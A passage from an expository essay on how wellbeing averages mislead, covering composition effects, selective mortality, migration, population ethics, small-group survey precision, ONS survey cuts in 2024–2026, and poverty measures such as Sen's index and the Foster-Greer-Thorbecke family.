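Relabelling people has the same effect as people moving house. In cancer medicine, better scans find small tumours that doctors would once have missed, so some patients move from a less severe stage to a more severe one. They are sicker than most of the group they leave but healthier than most of the group they join, so average survival rises in both stages even if no patient lives longer. Similarly, a council could raise average life satisfaction both inside and outside its "deprived areas" by redrawing their boundary, even if nobody became more satisfied.

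Kitagawa's method doesn't detect this. Applied to areas A and B, it gives a gain of 0.71 within areas and a loss of 0.71 from changing shares. The two cancel, which is correct for the six people together, but neither reflects a change in anyone's life. The method counts a change in a group's mean as a change in its members' lives, which is safe only if the members are the same people or at least similar ones.

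People sometimes confuse the Will Rogers effect with Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison comes out one way in every group and the other way when the groups are combined. The district is an example of Simpson's paradox, since owners and renters both became less satisfied while the district's mean rose. The overall mean misleads there because the groups' shares shifted, so the group means are a better guide to how residents' lives changed. But analysts can't always trust the more detailed figures, because in the Will Rogers example the group means mislead and the overall mean is right.

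### Why surviving older people look happier

Surveys taken at a single time often find that life satisfaction is lowest in middle age and higher among older people, even though ill health and bereavement become more common with age. Perhaps less satisfied people tend to die earlier, which would raise the average among those who survive.

Hudomiet, Hurd and Rohwedder (2020), in *The Age Profile of Life-satisfaction After Age 65 in the U.S.*, tested this with the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years. They used 48,614 life-satisfaction ratings, from 1 to 5, given by 15,183 people aged 65 and over. They estimated how satisfaction changes with age in two ways. One was to compare people of different ages. The other was to take everyone who had answered in two successive rounds, average the changes from each starting age, and join these two-year changes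 end to end.

| Method | Age 65 | Age 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people of different ages | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| Linking changes in the same people | 3.91 | 3.52 |

The drop of 0.39 in the second row is nearly half a standard deviation. Satisfaction was fairly stable up to about age 75 and then fell faster and faster.

Within two years, 7.3% of less satisfied people died, compared with 4.4% of those who were very or completely satisfied. This difference raises the average satisfaction of the survivors, whatever its cause. The cause is probably illness, since satisfaction no longer predicted death once Hudomiet and colleagues controlled for health and other characteristics.

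Besides those who died, some people refused, and others had become too confused to answer, so a relative gave the interview and the survey skipped the satisfaction question. Altogether, about 11% of people aged 65 to 74 had no satisfaction score in the next round, compared with 37% of those aged 85 and over. The people with no score had earlier scored about 0.17 lower than those who answered again.

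A rough calculation suggests that these losses could explain most of the difference between the two rows. If 37% of a group leave and they score 0.17 below those who stay, the group's average rises by 0.06. Adding up such increases over the twelve two-year steps from 65 to 89 gives about 0.37, while the changes in the two rows differ by 0.46. Differences between people born in different decades may explain some of the rest.

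Studies elsewhere also find that survivors raise the average, but they differ on whether this explains its rise with age. *The happy survivor?* (2016) adjusted for deaths among 4,458 adults aged 50 and over. The adjustment lowered the curve, especially above 70, but satisfaction still increased with age. Becker and Trautmann (2022), in *Does Happiness Increase in Old Age?*, used a panel covering 20 countries and found the same pattern among people who took part in every round as in the full sample. They conclude that deaths affect the level of the curve but not its shape.

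The European and American results conflict less than they seem to. Becker and Trautmann left out everyone over 80, the ages when the American decline was fastest and deaths were most common. When they compared people only with their own earlier answers, without adjusting for health or marriage, life satisfaction peaked at about 69. These results suggest that averages for people in their eighties make ageing look better than it is, while the effect on averages for people in their sixties is small.

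Income statistics have the same problem. *The influence of selective mortality on poverty rates in later life*, a Swedish study of people born in 1926, starts from the fact that poorer people tend to die younger, which raises average income and lowers the poverty rate among the survivors. This can make pension policy look successful even when nobody's pension has risen.

### Migration and moving out

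Unlike people who die, migrants leave one country's average and enter another's. Their lives may also change, so composition effects and real changes can happen together.

*Does Migration Increase Happiness?* reports that the 2018 World Happiness Report, using a Gallup survey of about 36,000 migrants, found that they rate their lives about 9% higher, on average, after moving. Suppose a woman who scores 5 leaves a country that averages 4.5 for one that averages 7, and her score rises by 9% to 5.45. Both countries' means fall, because she was above average in the old country and is below average in the new one. She is better off and nobody is worse off, but anyone looking at the two national figures would think life had got worse in both countries.

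Emigration can raise or lower a country's average, depending on who leaves. In Latin America, and in Central and Eastern Europe, less satisfied people are more likely to say they want to emigrate. Across a wider set of 35 European and Central Asian countries, the least and the most satisfied people are the most likely to say so. If both groups leave, the mean may hardly change, but the share of low scorers could fall without anybody's life improving.

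Intentions are an imperfect guide to who leaves, and IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries for policymakers, calls this literature young and mostly correlational. It also notes that people's happiness can fall while they prepare to move, so an interview shortly before departure may give too low a score. Emigration probably has little effect on a country's mean in any one year. If 1% of people left and they were half a point less satisfied than everyone else, the mean would rise by only 0.005 points.

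Turnover in a neighbourhood is much faster. Suppose rents rise in a street of 100 adults and 40 of them move out. Their satisfaction averaged 6, and the 40 people who replace them average 8. The 60 who stay averaged 7 before, but they miss their old neighbours and now average 6.8. The street's mean rises from 6.6 to 7.28, even though satisfaction fell among the people who stayed.

How often this happens is disputed. *Gentrification and the Health of Legacy Residents*, from New York University's Furman Center, a housing research centre, discusses work by Ellen and Captanian, who cite evidence that gentrification displaces far fewer people than many assume. Long-standing residents who stay may gain from lower crime and better surroundings, or suffer from higher costs and broken social ties. Even if nobody is forced out, a neighbourhood's average will probably rise if tenants leave at the usual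 rate and only better-off people can afford to replace them.

### When a higher average is the goal

Someone who prefers the outcome with the higher mean wellbeing, regardless of who is in it, is applying average utilitarianism. Its main rival, total utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing.

The average view has some appeal. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, observes that the number of future people doesn't seem important to many people, as long as humanity continues and there are enough people for rich and varied lives. A crowded world of barely tolerable lives does not seem better than a smaller, happier one.

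The problems start when we use the view to judge cases where people are added or removed. In the examples below, 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. This differs from a life satisfaction score of 0, which is just the lowest answer a survey allows.

| Change | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 8, then one more at 6 | 8 → 7.8 | 80 → 86 |
| Ten people at −10, then ten more at −8 | −10 → −9 | −100 → −180 |

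On the average view, the first change makes things worse, even though the new person has a good life and harms nobody. The second makes things better, even though it only adds ten people in misery.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the average view implies that a single person would be a better population than any number of people with very good lives, if that person's life were slightly better than theirs. It also implies that if one person were living in constant torture, adding millions whose torture was very slightly milder would be an improvement. Parfit also objected that whether it is good to have a child would depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives are part of the average. According to *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023), Jeff McMahan made this objection first.

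A defender of the average view has to decide what to average. *Average Utilitarianisms* (2014) points out that total utilitarians get the same answer whether they add up happiness person by person or moment by moment, while for average views the order matters a great deal.

If we average over the people alive at each moment, the painless death of everyone below the average would count as an improvement at that moment. Averaging whole lives avoids this, because a person who dies young remains in the average with a lower lifetime total. But it also makes the value of new lives depend on how happy past people were, including the ancient Egyptians. If past lives were very happy, adding good but less happy lives now counts as making things worse.

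A national wellbeing figure resembles the moment-by-moment version because it no longer includes people once they die. This is harmless when the figure describes how living people feel, but not when it is used as a target.

Grill tries to exclude the Egyptians by averaging only over people born in the same period and then adding up the periods' averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that this allows a Will Rogers effect, in which moving one person between periods raises both averages. In their example, three people have lifetime wellbeing of 11, 21 and 31. Delaying the middle one's birth moves her to the later period and raises the total, even though everyone ends up one point worse off.

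| | Born in period 1 | Average | Born in period 2 | Average | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21, 31 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 37 |
| Birth delayed | 30 | 30 | 10, 20 | 15 | 45 |

On Grill's view, the delayed birth is better, even though it is worse for all three people. Ordinary average and total utilitarianism both correctly rank it as worse. The example is also a reason not to judge a government by adding up local averages.

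Total utilitarianism avoids all these problems, because adding a good life always raises the total and adding a bad one always lowers it. But it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A thousand people with a wellbeing of 8 have a total of 8,000, while 100,000 people at 0.1 have a total of 10,000, so under total utilitarianism the huge population is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

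Critical-level views try to prevent this by subtracting a fixed amount $c$ for each person:

$$V = \sum_i (u_i - c)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s lifetime wellbeing. With $c = 2$, the thousand people at 8 are worth 6,000 and the 100,000 at 0.1 are worth −190,000. However, adding ten people at 1, whose lives are good, now counts as −10, while adding one person at −5 counts as only −7. Preferring the one miserable life to ten good ones is an example of what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view has the same problem, since ten people at 10 would average 8.6 after the arrival of one person at −5 but only 5.5 after the arrival of ten people at 1.

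Another reply is that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. This handles the town well, because the departure of the 20 low scorers wouldn't count as an improvement unless it made someone's life better. Parfit (2017) thought principles of this kind too narrow. They imply that it would not be worse if no people existed, since there would be nobody for whom it was worse. Another problem arises when a woman can either have a child now who would have a fairly difficult life, or wait and have a different child who would have a much better one. Having the first child would be worse for no one, yet most people think she has a reason to wait.

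These difficulties matter much less over a single year in one country, because nearly everyone is present at both the start and the end. Comparing the same people at both points is a sensible way to judge how their wellbeing changed, even if it can't settle how many people there should be.

### Checking for composition effects

The most direct check is a panel, which follows the same people over time. In the street with rising rents, it would show that satisfaction fell by 0.2 among those who stayed. That figure leaves out the 40 who left, and a survey that returns to addresses rather than people will lose them. A panel can also lose its less satisfied members, as the American study did. And everyone in a panel gets older, so it can be hard to tell the effects of ageing from the effects of a bad year.

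A cheaper method is to hold each group's share of the population fixed. If the district's statisticians had kept owners and renters at 50% each, they would have reported a fall in the average from 7.0 to 6.9. This method doesn't account for changes in who belongs to each group, such as when contented renters replace discontented ones.

Holding the population mix fixed can also remove real gains. Suppose 10% of people are unemployed and average 6, while everyone else averages 7.6. If half the unemployed find work and become as satisfied as other workers, the mean rises from 7.44 to 7.52. With the unemployment share held fixed, the mean doesn't change, because the gain is counted as a composition effect. Fixing the age mix is safer, since policy can't change anyone's age.

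A statistics office could also publish entries and exits. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the means of the people who stay, in the two years. If leavers are a share $\ell$ of the first year's population and average $m_L$, and newcomers are a share $n$ of the second year's and average $m_N$, then

$$\bar{s}_2 - \bar{s}_1 = (s_2 - s_1) + n\,(m_N - s_2) + \ell\,(s_1 - m_L)$$

For the street, this gives −0.2 from the people who stayed, +0.48 from the newcomers and +0.40 from the departures, which add up to the published rise of 0.68.

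Even this doesn't show what happened to the people who left. If the scores of the 40 who moved out fell from 6 to 5 in their new homes, the street's original 100 residents lost an average of 0.52 points. The loss would appear, if anywhere, in other places' figures, as low scores among new arrivals. Finding it means tracing people to their new addresses, which is expensive.

People who die have no later score. A statistics office can publish their last answers, as Hudomiet and colleagues did, so that readers can see how far deaths raised the average. But readers can't tell from the scores how much those deaths should count against the rise.

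## Breakdowns by group and the small groups they miss

Satisfaction fell among both owners and renters in the district while the overall average rose, and readers could tell only because each group had its own figure. Publishing a statistic separately for parts of the population is called disaggregation, and it works well for large groups. For example, ONS reports that 88.8% of men feel safe walking alone after dark, compared with 68.2% of women. A single figure for all adults would be about 78%, roughly 10 points from each.

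Breaking the figures down by group can work for the town too. Suppose the ten people who fell from 7 to 2 were among 30 workers at a factory that closed, and the other 20 workers' scores stayed the same. The town's mean rose by 0.05, but the factory workers' mean fell by 50/30, or about 1.7. A table by employer would make this obvious, but only if the town had recorded where people worked and somebody thought to split the figures that way. A national survey would probably have no respondents from the factory.

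### How many answers a group needs

A group's average comes with a margin of error. If a survey picks $n$ members of the group at random and their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average would vary from one sample to another with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. About 95% of samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin is

$$m = 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

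The table uses a standard deviation of 1.8 and the approximate numbers of people who answer the ONS wellbeing questions, 20,000 a quarter and 90,000 a year.

| Group's share of adults | Answers in a quarter | Margin | Answers in a year | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | ±0.02 | 90,000 | ±0.01 |
| 10% | 2,000 | ±0.08 | 9,000 | ±0.04 |
| 1% | 200 | ±0.25 | 900 | ±0.12 |
| 0.1% | 20 | ±0.79 | 90 | ±0.37 |

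In the UK, 0.1% of adults is more than 50,000 people. If a survey gets only 20 answers from a group that size, those answers could average 7.5 when the group's true mean is 6.8 or 8.2.

Detecting a change is harder, because the estimates for both quarters have a margin of error. If the survey interviews different people each time, the margin for the change is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 1.1 points. Becoming unemployed is associated with an average drop of about 0.7 points. So even if all of those 50,000 people lost their jobs in the same quarter, the survey would probably not show a statistically significant fall.

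The share of low scorers is no easier to estimate. If 15% of the group were low scorers, three times the national rate, an analyst would expect to find three among the 20. But a sample of 20 from a group with the national rate of 5% would include three or more about 8% of the time.

These margins are also too narrow, because real surveys interview several people in one household and give some answers more weight than others. If that raised the variance by half, the margin for 20 people would be nearly a full point. The margin also covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so it leaves out any error from missing members of the group who never answer surveys.

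Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people. To reduce it to 0.2 points, a survey needs about 310 members of the group. If the group is 0.1% of the population, that requires a random sample of about 310,000 people.

### Crossing categories

The worst-off people often belong to several categories at once, such as disabled private renters from a particular ethnic minority. Each characteristic added to a breakdown multiplies the number of groups the sample has to cover.

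| Breakdown | Cells | Average answers per cell, quarter | Average answers per cell, year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries and regions | 12 | 1,667 | 7,500 |
| × 2 sexes | 24 | 833 | 3,750 |
| × 6 age groups | 144 | 139 | 625 |
| × 5 ethnic groups | 720 | 28 | 125 |
| × 3 types of housing tenure | 2,160 | 9 | 42 |
| × disabled or not | 4,320 | 5 | 21 |

Even a year's answers, split by six categories, leave an average of 21 people per cell, which again gives a margin of error of about 0.8. Most cells would have fewer, because a few very common combinations take up much of the sample.

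Breaking results down by area also widens the margin of error. Nation.Cymru's *More than 40% of people in Wales report discrimination* describes a 2026 survey by the charity Carnegie UK with 6,731 respondents, 519 of them in Wales. In the Welsh sample, 44% reported discrimination, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. For a group making up 5% of that sample, the margin would be about 19 points.

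### Other reasons a group has no figure

Some groups are missing from the tables because ONS withholds their results. It does not publish a wellbeing estimate based on fewer than 50 people, or a percentage with fewer than five people in its numerator, partly to protect privacy and partly because such figures are of poor quality. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population therefore gets no quarterly figure. It could get an annual mean, based on 90 people. But if 5% of them were low scorers, the expected number of low scorers would be 4.5, and ONS would have to withhold the percentage slightly more than half the time.

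A published estimate can still be imprecise. ONS grades estimates by dividing the standard error by the estimate, and calls a result of 5% or less "precise" and anything above 20% "unreliable". A mean of 7.5 from 50 people scores 3.4%, so it counts as precise even though its margin of error is half a point either way. Dividing by 7.5 makes the error look small, but nearly all the group differences of interest are smaller than a point. By contrast, an estimate that 5% of a group have low scores needs a sample of about 475 people to avoid being called unreliable.

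Statisticians often merge small groups into an "other" category to avoid withholding their results. If 20 people with an average wellbeing score of 5 are merged with 220 people who average 7.5, the category averages 7.3, a fairly normal figure that hides the smaller group's low score.

Other people answer the survey but don't say which group they belong to. Carr-Hill (2018), in *Finding and Counting Difficult to Reach Population Groups in the UK*, identifies Gypsy and Traveller people's reluctance to acknowledge their ethnic identity as the main problem in counting them. Their scores still go into the national mean, but the breakdown by group puts them in another category. If those who have been treated worst are the most reluctant, the group's published average will be too high as well as imprecise.

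People recorded in a group by mistake distort its average more when the group is tiny. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and 0.1% of everyone else ticks its box by accident, about half the people recorded in it don't belong to it. A true gap of two points between the group and everyone else would then look like a gap of about one.

Finally, a survey can't report on a characteristic its questions don't cover. If no question identifies people who grew up in foster care, no sample size will produce a figure for them. Carr-Hill notes that for people in institutions, the only information is often the type of institution, gender and perhaps age.

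### The UK's paused breakdowns

For several years ONS published an annual bulletin, *Personal Well-being in the UK*, with estimates for every local authority and for selected characteristics such as ethnicity and disability. In November 2023 it added more breakdowns by personal characteristics at users' request. The additions appeared in one edition before ONS paused the bulletin in late 2024.

In *Personal Well-being in the UK release*, a letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), ONS's Grant Fitzner explained that the bulletin existed mainly to provide detailed estimates, which the Annual Population Survey could no longer supply. He called the pause in the bulletin temporary and reported "limited concerns" among the main users. ONS continued to publish quarterly wellbeing estimates for the UK and for its countries and regions. *Annual Population Survey Quality*, a notice on Nomis,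 the ONS site for local labour market data, likewise reports that ONS considered the survey robust for national and headline regional figures but had concerns about smaller segments of the population.

In February 2026 ONS announced further cuts. It would scale back its wellbeing work, publish its main wellbeing dashboard once a year instead of quarterly, and run the Annual Population Survey with fewer resources. According to ONS's *Update on the future of the survey*, the savings would support the Living Costs and Food Survey, which is used in GDP and price statistics, and users would notice gradual effects from September 2026. The choice is understandable, since the regulator had pressed ONS to repair its core economic statistics, but it moves resources from the search for small groups to the measures that wellbeing statistics were supposed to supplement.

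Scotland lost more when the Scottish Government stopped paying for a boost to the survey's sample. In the year to September 2025, the boost supplied 11,320 people, or 55.4% of the survey's Scottish respondents, according to ONS. Without them, the margins of error on Scottish estimates will be about 50% wider. ONS warns that datasets after the one for calendar year 2025 will not be suitable for analysing smaller areas within Scotland.

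In August 2026 ONS stopped trying to regain accreditation, the regulator's mark of quality, for statistics from this survey. McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, wrote that the estimates would stop being "in development" and become ordinary official statistics, although ONS had reduced the boost sample and the number of interviewers. They want the regulator to assess the survey's planned replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, instead. Ed Humpherson, director general of the regulator, OSR, agreed in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* and moved *Personal Well-being in the UK* from suspended to cancelled accreditation. He stressed that this was not a judgement on the quality of the statistics.

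The UK still has quarterly national figures, which ONS last scheduled for 28 August 2026. But its detailed annual bulletin has lost its accreditation, and none of these letters and notices gives a date for its return. Approved researchers can still analyse the underlying answers. One partial substitute is the *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026) from DCMS, the government's culture department. It breaks down loneliness in England by demographic group and local authority area, but loneliness is only one part of wellbeing.

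OSR's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) recommends that producers explain where survey quality limits the use of estimates for particular groups. That would at least let readers tell a group that is doing fine from one whose wellbeing is unknown.

### Surveys built for one group

A statistics office can oversample a small group, which means deliberately interviewing more of its members than chance would select. If a group would normally supply 20 of a survey's 20,000 respondents and the office adds 290 more, the margin of error for the group's average is 0.2. The office then gives each member about a fifteenth of an ordinary respondent's weight in the national mean, so the extra interviews don't distort it.

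Finding members of a small group is the expensive part of surveying it. Interviewers looking for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population would have to knock on random doors and ask about 1,000 people for each member they found. If half the group lives in areas where it makes up 10% of residents, interviewers working there need to ask only about ten. But the results describe only that half. If members in those areas have an average wellbeing score of 5.5 and the others average 7, the survey average will be 5.5 for a group whose true mean is 6.25.

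The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights accepts a version of this compromise to survey Roma, whom general surveys rarely identify in useful numbers. For its 2021 survey, interviewers spoke face to face with more than 8,000 people who described themselves as Roma in eight EU countries, North Macedonia and Serbia. They worked mainly in areas with sizeable Roma populations. About 80% of those surveyed were at risk of poverty, compared with about 17% of the EU population as a whole. The EU defines being at risk of poverty as having a household income below 60% of the national median.

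The choice of interview areas is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Even if as many as half of all Roma lived outside these areas and were at no more risk of poverty than the general population, the overall rate would still be nearly 50%. But, as the Calcutta interviews showed, poverty is a poor guide to life satisfaction.

Even the less expensive sample boosts are vulnerable to budget cuts. When ONS introduced the Annual Population Survey in 2004, it included a boost meant to reach 500 economically active adults in every local authority district. According to Nomis, ONS withdrew the boost from January 2006 to save money.

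### Pooling years and borrowing from similar groups

Combining several years of answers takes almost no extra work. With 90 answers a year, three years give 270, and the margin of error falls from 0.37 to 0.21. ONS offers a three-year dataset of around 320,000 people for this kind of analysis but advises against using it to follow change over time. One reason is that pooling dilutes recent changes. If a group's mean falls by 1.5 points in the third year, the pooled mean falls by only 0.5.

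A more ambitious method is multilevel regression with poststratification, which uses information about similar people to improve the estimate for a small group:

1. The analyst fits a model that predicts scores from characteristics such as age, region and tenure, and lets each group differ somewhat from the prediction.
2. The model estimates the mean for every combination of characteristics, including combinations with very few respondents.
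3. The analyst averages these estimates, using census counts to give each combination its proper share of the population.

The borrowing happens in the first two steps. In the simplest version, the estimate for group $j$ is a compromise between the group's own average, $\bar{s}_j$, and the model's prediction, $\hat{m}_j$:

$$\hat{\mu}_j = \lambda_j\,\bar{s}_j + (1-\lambda_j)\,\hat{m}_j \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}$$

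Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of groups' true means around the model's predictions. If $\tau$ is 0.3 points, a group with 2,000 respondents gets a $\lambda$ of 0.98, so its estimate depends almost entirely on its own answers. A group with 20 respondents gets a $\lambda$ of 0.36, which leaves a weight of 0.64 on the model's prediction.

For most small groups, this makes the estimate more accurate. With 20 answers, the typical error falls from 0.40 points to 0.24. But suppose a community of recent refugees has a true mean of 5.5, and the model predicts 7.5 from their ages, incomes and region. On average, their estimate will be 0.36 × 5.5 + 0.64 × 7.5, or about 6.8, which hides about two-thirds of the gap between their true mean and the prediction. The true mean would also fall outside the model's margin of error, which is about 0.5 points either side of the estimate.

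Borrowing makes the estimate worse for any group of 20 whose true mean is more than about 0.6 points from its prediction. If the differences follow a bell curve, only about one group in twenty is that far from its prediction, but these are the groups that someone looking for hidden misery most wants to find.

The refugees' own 20 answers would have been enough to reveal them, because their plain average of 5.5, give or take 0.8, is far below 7.5. A gap that large shows up even in a sample too small to measure a slight difference. Both the modelling and the 50-person rule would keep that result from being published. An analyst can guard against this by checking the plain averages for large departures from the model, and by adding whatever makes the group unusual to the predictors. If the predictors included whether people were waiting for asylum decisions, as many of these refugees were, and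 the model predicted 6 instead, the estimate would be 5.8. A predictor can be added only if the survey included a question about it.

### False alarms, privacy and scattered suffering

Statisticians have good reason to distrust searches through hundreds of small groups. If nothing changes in 144 groups, about seven will still show a "significant" change at the usual 5% level. The smallest groups will also tend to fill both the top and the bottom of any ranking, because their averages vary most by chance. ONS gives sample sizes as one reason simply ranking local authorities by their scores can mislead.

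A strict correction, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, would nearly double the margin for each group, from 0.30 to 0.55 in a quarterly cell of 139 people, and so hide more real falls. It is probably better to treat the first significant result as a reason to look again. If the survey interviews fresh samples in the following quarters and nothing has changed, the chance that any of the 144 groups differs significantly from its old level twice running, in the same direction, is under one in five. Checking again does much less harm than ignoring a community whose wellbeing has collapsed, though a group with 20 respondents may need an extra sample to make the second check useful.

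Privacy is harder to compromise on, because the people at risk are often the ones the breakdown is meant to help. Even a minimum group size doesn't fully protect them. Suppose a council publishes a mean of 7.00 for the 51 carers who answered its survey, and a mean of 7.10 for the 50 of them who are not Travellers. The scores add up to 357 for the first group and 355 for the second, so the remaining carer, the only Traveller, answered 2. A neighbour who knows she took part can then work out how she rated her life. Statistics offices therefore have to check tables against one another, and sometimes withhold a large group's figure to protect a small one. Giving approved researchers secure access to the answers is less risky than publishing every table, but the public then learns about a group only if someone chooses to study it. Some people would also rather not be identifiable in official data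 at all, and wanting to help them doesn't override that.

Breakdowns can also miss people who are spread thinly across groups, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix this. Suppose the town's ten losers lived in ten different neighbourhoods of 98 adults, each with about ten of the people who gained a point. Every neighbourhood's average would rise by about 0.05. A table by age or tenure would show a similar rise if the losers were spread evenly across those categories too. Someone whose partner has become violent, or who has developed constant pain, could be in any of them.

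This may be the usual situation. If group means had a standard deviation of 0.3 and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.8, differences between groups would account for about 3% of the variance in scores ($0.3^2/1.8^2$). The other 97% would be between people in the same group, which a table of group averages doesn't show.

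## Counting people below a threshold

A count of low scorers will show that ten people's lives have collapsed in ten different neighbourhoods, which a table of group averages won't. When ten people in the town fell from 7 to 2, the mean still rose, but the number of low scorers went from 40 to 50, or from 4.1% to 5.1% of the 980 adults. That increase would have been the same however many other people in town moved from 8 to 9.

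This is the main reason for a statistics office to publish a threshold headcount. A headcount also doesn't require the steps on the response scale to be equal, and "one adult in 20" is easier to grasp than a mean of 7.5. But it records only which side of the threshold each person is on, so officials who have to reduce it get credit only for moving people across the threshold.

### Where ONS and Gallup draw the line

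ONS set the threshold for a low score at 4 or below, based on its interviews with the public. In the latest figures, more than 2.5 million adults scored in this range. The 2018 and 2023 figures in the table below come from *UK population becoming more anxious and less satisfied, ONS wellbeing report shows*, a news item from the British Safety Council, a workplace safety charity. The other figures come from ONS.

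| Period | Adults with low life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| October to December 2018 | 4.4% |
| April to June 2021 | 6.4% |
| October to December 2023 | 5.8% |
| October to December 2025 | 4.9% |
| January to March 2026 | 5.0% |

ONS classes a fall in this share as a "positive change". It usually compares the latest figure with those from one year and five years earlier. The five-year comparison for late 2025 shows an improvement because it starts during the pandemic, and ONS warns that this partly reflects recovery from an unusually bad period.

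Gallup asks people where they stand on its ladder now and where they expect to stand in about five years. It classes them as "suffering" if both answers are 4 or below, "thriving" if they answer at least 7 for the present and at least 8 for the future, and "struggling" otherwise. Gallup has reported suffering rates from under 1% in Denmark to 40% in Zimbabwe.

A woman who rates her present life at 0 but expects to reach 5 is therefore classed as struggling, not suffering. If she lowers her forecast to 4, she is classed as suffering, even though her rating of the present hasn't changed. People in most countries expect their lives to improve, so a count of the suffering will miss many people who rate their present lives very low.

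Gallup chose its cut-offs by analysing how ladder scores related to health problems, daily feelings and other experiences among hundreds of thousands of people in more than 150 countries. People in the suffering group are more likely to lack food and shelter and to be in physical pain. That is good evidence that the category identifies people in trouble, but not that anything changes abruptly between 4 and 5. If health gets steadily worse all the way down the ladder, any cut-off would produce two groups with different health.

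The count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In the town's original table, 40 people scored 4 or below and 180 scored 6 or below.

### Sen's objections to headcounts

Economists who study poverty have argued about headcounts for decades. Amartya Sen made the case against them in *Poverty* (1976). He distinguished deciding who is poor from combining what is known about the poor into one index. Researchers had worked hard on where to draw the poverty line, but then mostly just counted the people below it.

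Sen proposed two conditions for a poverty measure:

1. Monotonicity: if a person below the line loses income and nothing else changes, measured poverty should rise.
2. Transfer: if a person below the line loses income to somebody richer and nothing else changes, measured poverty should rise.

A headcount fails the first because a fall from 4 to 0 doesn't change it. It also fails the second. Suppose a council closes a day centre and spends the money on a job scheme. A man who relied on the centre falls from 2 to 1, and a woman on the scheme rises from 4 to 5. The number of low scorers goes down by one, which would count as progress under ONS's rules.

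Better data don't solve this. Sen noted that researchers debating whether rural poverty in India was rising had taken great care over consumption data and prices, but had still relied almost entirely on headcounts. He also quoted Friedrich Engels's complaint that many of England's poor had disappeared from the count after a change in the poor law.

One alternative is the poverty gap, which adds up how far everyone below the line falls short of it. The US Social Security Administration used this measure. The gap rises when a poor person gets poorer, but it doesn't change when money moves between two people who both stay below the line.

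Sen's own index weights each person's gap by their rank. With five people below the line, the poorest person's gap gets a weight of 5, the next poorest person's a weight of 4, and so on. For a large number of poor people, it works out as

$$S = H\,[\,I + (1-I)\,G\,]$$

where $H$ is the share of people below the line, $I$ is their average gap as a fraction of the line, and $G$ is the Gini coefficient of inequality among them, which is 0 if they all have the same income. Sen called his approach ordinal because setting the weights requires knowing only who is worse off than whom. But the gaps themselves are amounts of money. An analyst who replaced incomes with life satisfaction scores would have to assume that the steps on the scale are equal.

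Sen believed his index met both conditions, but it can fail the transfer condition when the recipient crosses the line. Suppose two people in a group of five are below a line of 5, one at 1 and the other at 4. If a point moves from the poorer one to the other, they end up at 0 and 5, and the index falls from 0.26 to 0.20.

### A formula that counts large gaps more

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, proposed a family of measures with a simpler way of giving weight to the poorest. If $n$ is the size of the population, $z$ the line and $x_i$ the income or score of person $i$, then

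$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i<z}\left(\frac{z-x_i}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sum covers only people below the line. With $\alpha = 0$, each of them counts as 1, and the formula gives the headcount. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives the poverty gap per head of the population, as a fraction of the line. With $\alpha = 2$, it squares each gap, so one person four points below the line counts as much as 16 people one point below it. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, describes $\alpha$ as a measure of how averse a society is to inequality among its poor.

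These measures are decomposable, meaning the national figure is the population-weighted average of the figures for separate groups. An office could therefore work out how much of the national total comes from renters, say, or from Wales. The squared measure also satisfies both of Sen's conditions. In the group of five, the transfer from the person at 1 to the person at 4 raises the sum of the squared gaps from 17 to 25.

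### Four points to give

Suppose five people rate their life satisfaction at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the line is 5, and an official has four whole points to hand out. The official could try to minimize either the number of people below the line or the sum of their squared gaps from it.

| | Scores | People below the line | Total gap | Total of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5 | 11 | 31 |
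| Fewest people below the line | 1, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| Smallest squared gaps | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

To minimize the headcount, the official gives one point to each person at 4, two to the person at 3, and nothing to the people at 1 and 2. To minimize squared gaps, the official instead helps the people at 1, 2 and 3, but everyone stays below the line, so the headcount doesn't change. The mean rises from 2.8 to 3.6 under both policies, so comparing means wouldn't reveal the difference between them.

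Concentrating help on people just below a threshold is often called triage, after the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, since a doctor doing triage doesn't pass over badly wounded people because they are further from recovery.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved that the pattern is general. They assumed that a policymaker has a fixed budget, can give any amount to any poor person and can't take from anyone. Under the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke family, the best use of the budget depends on $\alpha$:

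1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, which includes the headcount, the money should go to the richest of the poor.
2. If $\alpha$ is exactly 1, any division works equally well, provided no one gets more than they need to reach the line.
3. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the money should go to the poorest, bringing them up to a common level.

Without the ban on taking from anyone, a headcount target can reward making the poorest even poorer. If the official had six points instead of four, the first four would lift three people as before, leaving two. The person at 2 needs three, so the official could take the missing point from the person at 1. The headcount would fall from two to one, and the worst-off person would be at 0.

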